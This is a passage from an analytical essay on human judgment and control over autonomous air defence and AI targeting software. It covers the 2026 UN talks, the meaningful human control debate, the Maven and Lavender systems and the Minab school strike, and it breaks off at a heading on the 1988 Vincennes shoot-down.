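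China told the UN talks in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that almost nothing qualifies. A weapon would have to be lethal, work without human intervention throughout its task, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. A Patriot battery in automatic mode falls outside the definition because its crew can switch it off.

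In a 2022 paper, China added a class of "acceptable" autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Taken literally, this is stricter than the American directive, which lets senior officials approve a weapon that nobody can stop. But the paper is a diplomatic proposal and offers no way to check whether a weapon meets the condition. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Chinese delegation supported developing further rules by consensus but did not mention the human role, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

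### What the law of war requires of people

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies whether or not a state has a policy on AI. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the relevant duties most fully. Most states have joined it, though the United States and Türkiye have not. The protocol defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, "whether in offence or in defence", so air defence crews have to follow its rules on attacks.

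Distinction means that forces may direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. The duty concerns whatever is actually in the sky. A ballistic missile is always a military object, but something tracked under the label "ballistic missile" may not be, because the label can be wrong.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Debris from an interception over a city can kill people, although letting the missile land would usually be worse. Someone has to make that comparison, and if the system will fire automatically, they have to make it before the crew selects automatic mode.

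The duty of precaution is the most useful of these rules for a console designer. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An attacker must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so a crew with ten seconds is expected to check less than one with ten minutes. The crew's lack of time does not excuse a commander who had a week to study the airline routes. A supervising crew can meet the duty to suspend only if the display lets them notice the mistake and the stop control works in time.

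None of these duties requires a person to approve every shot. The United States stresses that the law binds people, and that the weapon need not make legal judgments. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes and helps develop this law, also starts from the principle that the law binds people, but draws a stricter conclusion from it. If a person judges an attack lawful at noon and the weapon fires at six, that judgment still applies only if the facts behind it remain true. The ICRC therefore recommended in 2021 that states ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and limit the targets, duration, area and scale of use of the others. It also recommended effective supervision, with time to intervene.

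The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats two demands about targets. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence or that have people as their target profile. The second is to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships. Other objects are military only while they are used that way. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that still had the bus on its target list would then hit civilians. Neither rule would affect automatic missile defence.

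### The United Nations talks

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a 1980 treaty that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members, now 128 states, began discussing lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2014 and later handed the work to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that all the others support.

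The most detailed version of the human role is in a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures by which states should ensure it:

- a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations
- effects that the people responsible can anticipate and control, with limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements
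- no significant change to the mission parameters by the system itself, including through machine learning during the mission
- timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon destroys or disables itself
- a defined perimeter and a restriction to military objects

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to stay within limits on time and area and other relevant operational constraints, but it does not specifically mention the number of engagements. In air defence, a limit on that number could reduce the harm from errors but also weaken the defence. If a battery could fire at no more than four targets before an officer renewed its permission, a fault in its identification software could make it shoot down at most four aircraft by mistake. But in an attack by 30 missiles, the same limit could leave an airfield undefended while the officer renewed the permission.

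The draft also said that states should "prevent and mitigate" automation bias "as much as possible". This clause named no measures, so a government could comply by making a minor addition to a training course. The draft did separately ask for understandable interfaces and for training on what the weapon can and cannot do.

#### The September cuts

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. On 3 September its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a shorter draft. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he had removed a paragraph against manufacturing or transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law of war. He did so because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. Switzerland called the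 remaining text the minimum basis for going further and warned against any more deletions.

More deletions followed the next day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), a news agency's summary of reporting by The Washington Post, describes nearly 15 hours of revisions by American and Russian diplomats. They removed the requirement that weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner, and a provision that humans review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The talks were held behind closed doors, so there will be little public record of why particular phrases were removed.

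The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 compared the final report with a draft of 5 June in 한겨레21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). The words for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability had all gone. So had the limit on the number of engagements, the review of later modifications, and the rule against changing targets or mission parameters without a human. (Türkiye was still commenting on a paragraph about mission parameters on the final evening, so some version of that rule either fell in the last hours or survives in weaker form.)

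Russia, India and Israel objected that terms such as explainability had no clear meaning. A speaker from the University of Nottingham answered with definitions, including one of traceability as recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn, and Pakistan replied that nobody had asked for it. An engineer could work with the definitions, and NATO's members, including the United States and Türkiye, had adopted three of the four terms as principles five years earlier. The meaning of the terms was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

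The group also dropped a ban on using a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires. Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available, and that a weapon can be lawful even if its effects are not foreseeable. The United States thought the clause repeated another one, which limited the weapons to lawful use. Austria could not understand the objections, since the clause had long been in the draft and restated existing duties. Austria seems right, because the clause required no more foresight than the law already does. If the clause only repeated existing law, removing it changed no legal duty, but it removed a question that a test team could have tried to answer.

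#### "Human judgment and control" or "control and human judgment"

The adopted report still requires "control and human judgment" for compliance with the law. Earlier drafts had "human judgement and control", and delegations argued over the word order. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Pakistan, Portugal and others feared a machine could exercise the control if "human" applied only to "judgment". In 2025, Pakistan had described judgment as deciding whether a target is lawful, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive and whether the attacker has taken feasible precautions. It described control as the power to act on those decisions by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target.

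The fear is reasonable, because the new word order makes it easier for a government to argue for less human control, even though it does not rule such control out. In March the American delegation had opposed the term "human control" and reportedly offered "good faith human judgment and care" instead. Under that wording, an officer who judges the situation well in the morning has exercised judgment even if the stop button is broken by the afternoon.

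Shortly before the adoption, Türkiye's delegate said that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of use, according to the United Nations transcript of the session. Russia told the September preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. A standard on those terms gives a government about as much freedom as "appropriate levels of human judgment" does.

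The UN group was firmer about which weapons its description covers. The chair recorded that the description depends on what a system can do, not on what it was designed for. On that reading, Patriot counts as an autonomous weapon because it has an automatic mode, which agrees with the American directive. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets from a whole class of them, much as the directive does. The United States exempts most automatic air defence from senior review. The UN description has no matching exemption, but it allows for a later agreement to exclude some types of system.

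Austria regretted the last-minute deletion of important paragraphs, but Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) judged the text a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

#### The Review Conference

The convention's members met for their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026 and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), they gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether it will be binding until the drafting is complete. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

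The treaty advocate Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording weakened during the last night. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became one for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the text on the screen was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been deleted.

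Switzerland, which presided, called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The change of verb probably matters less than the consensus rule, because any government that dislikes the draft in 2028 can block it from becoming binding. Until then, people who design consoles or write firing procedures have no new international obligations.

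### The texts side by side

| Text | Binding? | Who must act | At what moment | Advisory software covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK policy and JSP 936 | Inside UK defence | Supervisor or whoever sets the limits; a named senior officer | From design onward; during use or when setting limits | Yes |
| NATO principles | No | Member states and their forces | Whole life; deactivation when behaviour is unintended | Yes |
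| China's 2022 paper | No | Unspecified humans | At any time during use | No |
| Political Declaration | No | Senior officials and trained users | Before and during use | Yes |
| ICRC recommendations | No | States, commanders and supervisors | Limits before use, supervision during it | No |
| UN group's 2026 report | No | States and their forces | During use, with measures over the whole life | No |
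| Additional Protocol I | Yes, for its parties | Whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack | Before the attack and while it can still be stopped | Not by name, but its users keep their duties |

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I on reviewing new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Its argument starts from two claims that most governments accept: it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, does not meaningfully control the weapon. A rule that only requires a human somewhere in the process is therefore not enough, and the law has to specify what that human must know and be able to do.

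A 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes for Article 36 sets out what human control of weapons requires. It says the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the result they want, how the weapon works and the place where they will use it. A human must be able to act and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable. Article 36 also asks for control over individual attacks, so that a commander cannot approve a month of them in advance.

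In September, the UN group kept the word "control" but deleted predictability and reliability. These deletions look more serious because the ICRC had called both essential to making human control meaningful.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more exact account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They drew on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted this into two conditions for systems of people and machines.

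The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose the commander's reason for firing is to stop missiles while sparing airliners. The battery must then hold its fire if the object on the radar is an airliner. A test team can check this by feeding the battery recorded airliner tracks. If it fires at any of them, it is not tracking the commander's reasons, however closely the operator is watching.

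The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand what the system can do and to recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects. Being the officer on duty is not enough. If the engineer knew about a fault but had no say in when the battery fired, and the commander chose automatic fire without knowing about the fault, each would meet only half of the condition.

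This account explains why having a person press the button is neither necessary nor sufficient for human control. Campaigners may not welcome its implication that a weapon could satisfy both conditions while operating alone for days, if it tracked human reasons very well and a well-informed commander had deployed it.

American officials and others object that "meaningful" is as vague as "appropriate". Neither word specifies a time in seconds or gives two reviewers a way to settle a disagreement. States that support "meaningful human control" do not agree on what it requires, and a government could endorse it and then declare that its existing practice meets the standard.

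Supporters reply that law often relies on terms of this kind. Additional Protocol I forbids "excessive" harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and lawyers have made those words more specific through cases and military manuals. Supporters also argue that the two standards rule out different things. An official may decide that almost no human judgment is appropriate once a weapon is in use, but that decision does not give meaningful control to a person who does not understand the weapon and cannot affect it.

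The reply is right on that last point. Meaningful human control sets a minimum standard, and it is possible to see when a weapon fails the conditions on information and understanding. The phrase does not settle how much information or time is enough, which is most of the problem for an engineer. It would gain that detail only if a treaty body or a court had the power to interpret it, and the Review Conference created neither.

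### One engagement under two standards

Suppose a battery defends an airfield near a city. After an intelligence warning of a missile attack, the commander switches to automatic engagement at 6 p.m. for one hour, in one sector and against ballistic missiles only. At 6.20 the radar detects a fast, descending object. The software labels it a ballistic missile and gives the officer at the console 15 seconds to stop the launch. The officer sees nothing wrong and does not intervene, so the software fires at the object, which is in fact a missile.

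The battery easily meets the British standard of context-appropriate human involvement, because the commander set the limits and the officer supervised, and either can count as involvement under the policy. It can also meet the standard of meaningful human control if the commander knew how often the software mislabels tracks and the officer could see enough on the screen to spot an error. Neither standard requires a person to approve the shot. The same battery would fail both if someone had left it in automatic mode for a week beneath a busy airline route, with no limits and nobody watching.

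Another version of this case differs only in what people knew. Tests had shown that the software sometimes labels a steeply descending aircraft as a missile. The manufacturer told the procurement office, but nobody told the commander. The officer's screen shows a red symbol and a countdown, with no altitude, speed or flight history. The missile is real, so the battery hits the right target and no one complains.

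This engagement fails the standard of meaningful human control. The commander lacked accurate information about the weapon, and the officer had 15 seconds but no way to use them. The engagement also fails the tracking condition because the battery might have fired just the same at an airliner, so the good result was partly luck.

The outcome under British policy is less certain. The commander set limits and the officer supervised, so the human involvement that the policy describes was formally present. The ministry's separate principle of understanding could cover the fault, since it requires relevant individuals to have an appropriate understanding of the system and its outputs. But a reviewer would first have to establish that the commander and the console officer are "relevant individuals" for this fault, and that a general course on the system did not give them an appropriate understanding.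 A careful reviewer would probably reach both conclusions, but one under pressure to approve the battery could stop after confirming that the commander had set a sector and a time limit.

If 12 missiles arrived during the hour instead of one, Article 36's demand for control over individual attacks would raise another difficulty. If the raid counts as one attack, the commander's single decision could cover it. If each interception counts as an attack, that decision looks more like the blanket approval the group wants to prevent, and the commander would have to reconsider between salvos, losing some of the time that automatic fire was supposed to save. This problem does not arise under the British policy, which does not count attacks.

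## Applying the rules to AI that advises but does not fire

A Patriot battery in automatic mode launches its own missiles, so every standard for autonomous weapons applies to it in some form. In many attacks on ground targets, however, no machine fires without a person's decision. For example, a program searches images and reports and proposes a building as a target, an officer approves it, and a pilot bombs it the next day. Neither the bomb nor the aircraft is autonomous, but the program may have had more influence than the pilot over which building the bomb hit.

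### Why weapons rules miss the software

Directive 3000.09 leaves out stand-alone programs that recommend targets, so its requirements for senior review, realistic testing and retesting after a change do not apply to them. The directive does not require an armed force to measure how often the target list is wrong, however thoroughly it tests a bomb's guidance. The UN talks also concern weapons, and diplomats dropped the draft's provision on reviewing targets that AI had identified.

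The law of war and general policies such as Britain's JSP 936 still apply. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the U.S. Army developed its targeting software, also points to a 2021 Pentagon memorandum on responsible AI. None of these sets an error rate for a test team to meet or a number of minutes to protect.

The exclusion originally made sense. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that militaries have used decision support systems since the 1970s, when the software relied on hand-built decision trees. A general who consults a map or a spreadsheet still makes the decision, so requiring three senior officials to approve the spreadsheet would be unreasonable. The argument for it is weaker when a program proposes the targets itself. An officer can refuse any building on a list of 400, but will probably never consider one that is not on it,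 and the program has already labelled every entry a target.

### One recommendation from data to strike

Suppose three long well-drilling trucks are parked in a walled yard at the edge of a town. A military database lists the yard as an army depot, and nobody has checked the entry for six years. The attacking force uses software like the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting platform, which the data company Palantir builds. Military commands arrange the targeting steps differently and may merge some of them when a target is about to move.

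**Data.** The software gathers images, radar returns, intercepted signals and database entries. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. At this stage, the analyst who maintains the depot entry can easily correct it. Later reviewers depend on the sources engineers have connected. If another analyst's note about the drilling company is in an unconnected system, reviewers can't tell from their screens that it exists.

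**Detection.** A computer-vision model, which recognises objects in pictures, finds the rigs and labels them as missile launchers. Maven puts a yellow box around each detection, and an analyst can look at the image and reject the label. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, that put Maven's accuracy in identifying objects at about 60 percent, against 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Those figures are too old to describe the current models, but they show why someone has to look at the picture. Objects the model misses are harder to catch than false labels, because an analyst who moves from box to box may never notice an unmarked playground beside the yard.

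**Nomination.** The detection becomes a nomination, a proposal to attack this yard, with a location, a description and a priority. The two mistakes now seem to confirm each other, because one would expect to find launchers at a depot. Someone has also set the minimum confidence score for a detection to go forward. A reviewer who sees only "missile launcher, 82 percent" does not learn that the model ranked "drilling rig" second.

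At the checking stage, analysts compare the nomination with other evidence and with the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals and schools. This is the drillers' best remaining chance, because a checker can open the original image, ask how old the database entry is and study how people use the yard over several days. The chance is smaller if the checker reads only a summary. Large language models in Maven can search for patterns across thousands of detections and answer questions about documents, but a fluent summary of "activity at the depot" could easily omit the age of the entry.

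**Legal review.** A military lawyer considers whether the yard is a lawful target and whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. If the file wrongly describes the yard as a depot with launchers, the lawyer may write a well-reasoned opinion based on false facts. The lawyer can still ask when anyone last verified the entry and refuse to go on without a date.

At the approval stage, the commander sees the target nomination next to a choice of aircraft and missiles, which Maven compares by time to strike, distance and fuel. This information helps the commander decide how to attack, but they have to ask separately for anything that bears on whether to attack.

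**Strike.** The user can order the attack from the same screen. Live drone video might still show workers climbing on the rigs before the weapon hits, and the attackers would then have to call off the strike if they could. Afterwards, analysts assess the damage. If they check only whether the missile hit the yard, they will record a destroyed depot in the database and miss the mistake.

The analyst, the checker, the lawyer, the commander and whoever watched the video have by now all had a chance to stop the attack. If each had an independent one-in-two chance of spotting the error, it would get past all five about 3 percent of the time. But if all five trusted the same database entry, the error could get past them almost every time. A reviewer therefore needs to find out both how many people signed the file and how many of them looked at different evidence.

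### Maven in exercises and in the war with Iran

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, at first to analyse drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after employees protested, and Palantir took its place. CSIS infers from Palantir's claims about growth that the Maven Smart System now has roughly 80,000 users.

The best-known measure of its effect comes from the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Probasco reports that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the targeting cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That cell had more than 2,000 people and is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history.

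This is strong evidence that the software saves labour but weaker evidence about judgment. The exercises ended with live rounds fired at practice targets, so a wrong nomination killed nobody, and the published comparison gives no error rates. Probasco describes one useful check, in which soldiers noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. Those soldiers had 90-day development cycles and access to engineers, which a headquarters in its first week of war may not have.

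The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the system. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons for them. Maven included Claude, Anthropic's language model, and The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. CSIS supports the more modest claim that Maven as a whole helped people strike that many. Neither account gives the number of nominations that people refused, so the total does not show how carefully anyone checked them.

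### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's military has used two advisory systems in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and Lavender searches data about people to flag suspected members of armed groups. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported that Lavender was wrong in about one case in ten. It also reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person the system flagged, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

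A third view comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*, an American study of how officer cadets respond to AI advice. In a footnote, they call the reports of reviews lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later press reporting, they conclude that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted in their rules of engagement. They give no review time of their own.

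Review logs could show how long reviews took, but Israel has not published them, and practice may have differed between units or months. The confidence level would matter even if every review was long. If commanders accept a setting at which one flagged person in ten is not a fighter, 100 of every 1,000 people flagged are on the list by mistake before review begins. The reviewer may have to find them using much the same data that led the software to flag them. A commander who knowingly chose that setting exercised judgment about the error rate, but not about any of the 100 people.

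### What an officer can check in six minutes and in 72 seconds

Suppose one officer approves nominations throughout an eight-hour shift. If 80 nominations arrive, the officer can spend at most six minutes on each. If 400 arrive, the maximum falls to 72 seconds. An hour of meals, questions and interruptions would reduce the six minutes to five and a quarter, and the 72 seconds to 63.

In six minutes, the officer can read the nomination, note the date of each source, compare the latest image with an older one, look up the site on the no-strike list and put a question to an analyst who answers at once. The officer cannot wait for a new satellite image or find out who uses the building at night, so doubtful cases have to be sent back. In 72 seconds, the officer can read a short summary, look at one image and check whether the software has raised a warning. Opening a second source could take most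 of the interval. Investigating one suspicious case for ten minutes would use up the time for eight nominations, which discourages officers from questioning cases at all.

The faster rate is close to what Army leaders hope to achieve with Maven, which according to Probasco is 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. With 20 people, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. If two people had to look at every target, each would have 36 seconds.

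The officer's signature looks the same at either pace. It identifies who accepted the nomination, which matters for accountability, but does not show whether that person opened the image. A reviewer can learn more from the officer's refusals, provided that tests have shown how often the software is wrong. Suppose one nomination in 20 is wrong and the errors are independent. On average, there would be four errors among 80 nominations and 20 among 400. The chance of no errors is $0.95^{80}$, or less than 2 percent, for the slower shift and about one in a billion for the faster one, so an officer who approved all 400 almost certainly approved some bad ones.

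Haste also adds to the effect of volume. If the officer caught three of the four errors at the slower pace but only five of the 20 at the faster one, wrong approvals would rise from one to 15, although nominations rose only fivefold. These catch rates are invented, and a real programme would have to measure its own.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the Iran war, an American attack hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. Most counts put the dead, mostly children, at between 150 and about 180. The evidence supports a narrower account than that of the critics who soon blamed AI. Much of that evidence comes from unnamed officials describing an inquiry that the Pentagon had not released by mid-October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the inquiry would not be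 released until after 3 November at the earliest.

There is good evidence that the United States was responsible for the strike. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had reached that conclusion, which agreed with satellite images and verified videos. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that the first two stages of the military's damage assessment also indicated American responsibility within a week. By early July, commanders had still not ordered the third stage, in which analysts examine all the relevant intelligence. An official told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace it.

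Reports also agree that the intelligence was out of date. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) gives a detailed summary of Bloomberg's findings, although it comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline goes further than its evidence. Walls and separate entrances apparently divided the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

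Cohen's sources say that senior commanders then bypassed alerts about severely outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. According to Erfan's summary, Central Command had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

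AI's part in this is less clear. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, reports that the officials who described the inquiry to Bloomberg listed heavy reliance on AI among the causes, along with the old data and the compressed schedule. Maven had cut the work of building and vetting target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag this site. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), however, cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who said that humans caused the error.

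These accounts are compatible. Some people left an error in the record and bypassed the warnings, while others may have checked less because they believed the software was checking for them. That would be a failure in how people used AI, even if no model misidentified the school.

Several facts that would settle AI's role are still missing from the public record:

- whether Maven proposed the site or took it from an older target list
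- whether any model examined an image of the school, and what label it gave
- whether Claude processed any information about the site
- whether the alerts that commanders bypassed appeared in Maven or in another program
- how long the person who approved the strike had, and what that person saw

In March, Central Command declined to comment on whether AI had a role in the strike, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that his company did not know whether anyone had used Claude in connection with the strike.

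Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". That is a reasonable position for a supplier whose customer owns the databases, but it becomes dangerous when the customer's staff believe the supplier is responsible, because then nobody is looking for the deficiencies. A procedure that named the person responsible for checking the age of each source would have exposed the misunderstanding before the war. That person could have opened the 2018 image and seen the playground within the six minutes of the slower shift, and perhaps within 72 seconds if the software had displayed the image.

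### Whether the software improves precaution or replaces it

Supporters can point out that people did this work badly without AI. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, recalls a 2015 American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians after forces misidentified them. Part of the difficulty is the amount of data. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, said that before such software his people spent about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it.

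Software that brings the sources together could therefore help an attacker meet the legal duty to verify a target. It could tirelessly compare every nomination with recent images and hold back any site whose database entry is more than a year old. After Minab, Palantir added functions of this kind to recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reported in September that Central Command had tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. By November, Palantir was promoting its software as a way to protect civilians, according to Time's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

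Critics doubt that people will use the tools this way. Wood and colleagues list the main objections, which are that such systems worsen automation bias and the bias toward action, frame options in ways that can undermine careful judgment, and may lead to more civilian harm. For example, an officer whose screen offers three ways to strike a yard may choose among them without asking whether to strike at all. Experiments on automation bias give these concerns some support, though officers with suitable education may resist the bias better than the public does.

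Much of the disagreement is about what commanders do with the time they save. If software cuts an hour of gathering data to five minutes, a headquarters can spend the other 55 minutes checking the target or preparing 11 more. The opening day in Iran suggests that, under pressure, commanders choose more targets. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it offers measurements only of speed and staffing. The claim may be true of an unhurried team, but showing that it holds for a team with a quota of 1,000 targets a day would require error rates.

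The new automatic checks could also lead staff to stop checking the images themselves. If staff expected Maven to catch stale data when it had no such function, they will probably expect it even more now that it does. An alert that works nine times in ten will help if people keep looking at the images, but if they stop, the tenth case will go unnoticed.

### Extending weapons duties to advisory software

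One option is to reinterpret existing law, which would need no new treaty. Additional Protocol I requires states to review the legality of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". The legal scholar Klaudia Klonowska argued in 2020 that these reviews should include AI decision support systems, since software that shapes attacks can count as a means or method even though it does no physical damage itself. But governments conduct the reviews themselves and publish little about them. The United States, which is not a party to the protocol, reviews weapons under its own policy.

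Lawmakers could also regulate the use of AI instead of the weapon, as the Senate committee's June draft did for AI that applies lethal force. Such language could cover a target list if lawmakers defined "apply" broadly enough, but under a narrow reading it would not cover the software in Maven, which does not itself apply force.

A defence ministry could also carry over the duties it already imposes on autonomous weapons. The table suggests what they might become.

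| Duty for a weapon | Equivalent for software that nominates targets | What a reviewer could ask to see |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic tests | Measure wrong and missed nominations, including with old data and in bad weather | Error rates for each type of target |
| New tests after a change | Rerun recorded cases after each update to a model or data source | Results before and after the update |
| Limits on time and area | Let nominations expire, and cap the number each person may approve per hour | Settings that the software enforces |
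| Understandable display | Show source dates, conflicting evidence and the model's second choice | The screen from an actual case |
| Means to end an engagement | Withdraw a nomination from every screen and alert the unit that will fire | Timed drills |
| Auditable technology | Keep a record of what the software used and what each person opened | The complete log of one strike |

The cap on approvals would be the most controversial item, because armies bought the software for speed and the cap limits it. It is also the only item that directly protects the officer's six minutes. Commanders could reasonably ask for an exception when enemy launchers are about to fire, but fixed buildings rarely justify one.

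Opponents of wider rules object that the category has no clear boundary. Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants to extend Maven beyond targeting to supply chains and budgets, and a program that orders spare parts does not need a senior weapons review. Wood and colleagues argue that regulators should stop writing rules for "AI" in general and address particular kinds of system and their uses. A rule could follow that advice by covering any function that nominates, ranks or clears a particular person or object for attack, whatever product contains it. Such a rule would cover Maven's yellow boxes but not the ordering of spare parts.

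Updates are a more practical problem. Developers of the 18th Airborne's system worked in 90-day cycles, and a review by senior officials could take longer. Such a review makes sense when an armed force introduces the software or gives it a new kind of target. For routine updates, a test team could rerun a fixed set of recorded cases in much less time and stop the update if the error rate rose.

### A supplier's limits and the Pentagon's response

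Anthropic tried to set limits through contract terms that barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their 2025 contract, the Pentagon demanded the right to "any lawful use". Its officials held that the government, not a company, should decide how its forces use a product within the law. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

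After Anthropic refused to change the terms, the Pentagon designated the company a "supply chain risk", which required defence contractors to remove Claude from their work for the department. In August 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the designation was illegal and permanently blocked it, as Prior (2026) reports in *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*. In April the federal appeals court in Washington had declined to lift a separate designation, made under another procurement law, because it did not want to force an unwanted supplier on the military during a war. That order was not final.

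The ruling in California did not put Claude back into Maven. The Pentagon said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quotes Palantir's technology chief as saying the change had no operational impact.

Even while they were in force, the contract terms had the same gap as the weapons rules. They prohibited fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to help people choose targets. Amodei said that if anyone had used Claude in connection with the Minab strike, that use would not have violated the company's limits.

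## Tracing how human control failed in air defence shoot-downs

Public accounts of the strike on the Minab school do not show what the person who approved it saw, or how long they had to decide. Investigators have established both for some air defence accidents, partly because ships record radar data. In one accident, a crew killed civilians. The others were cases of fratricide, in which forces mistakenly shot down or killed their own or allied personnel.

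### USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655 (1988)

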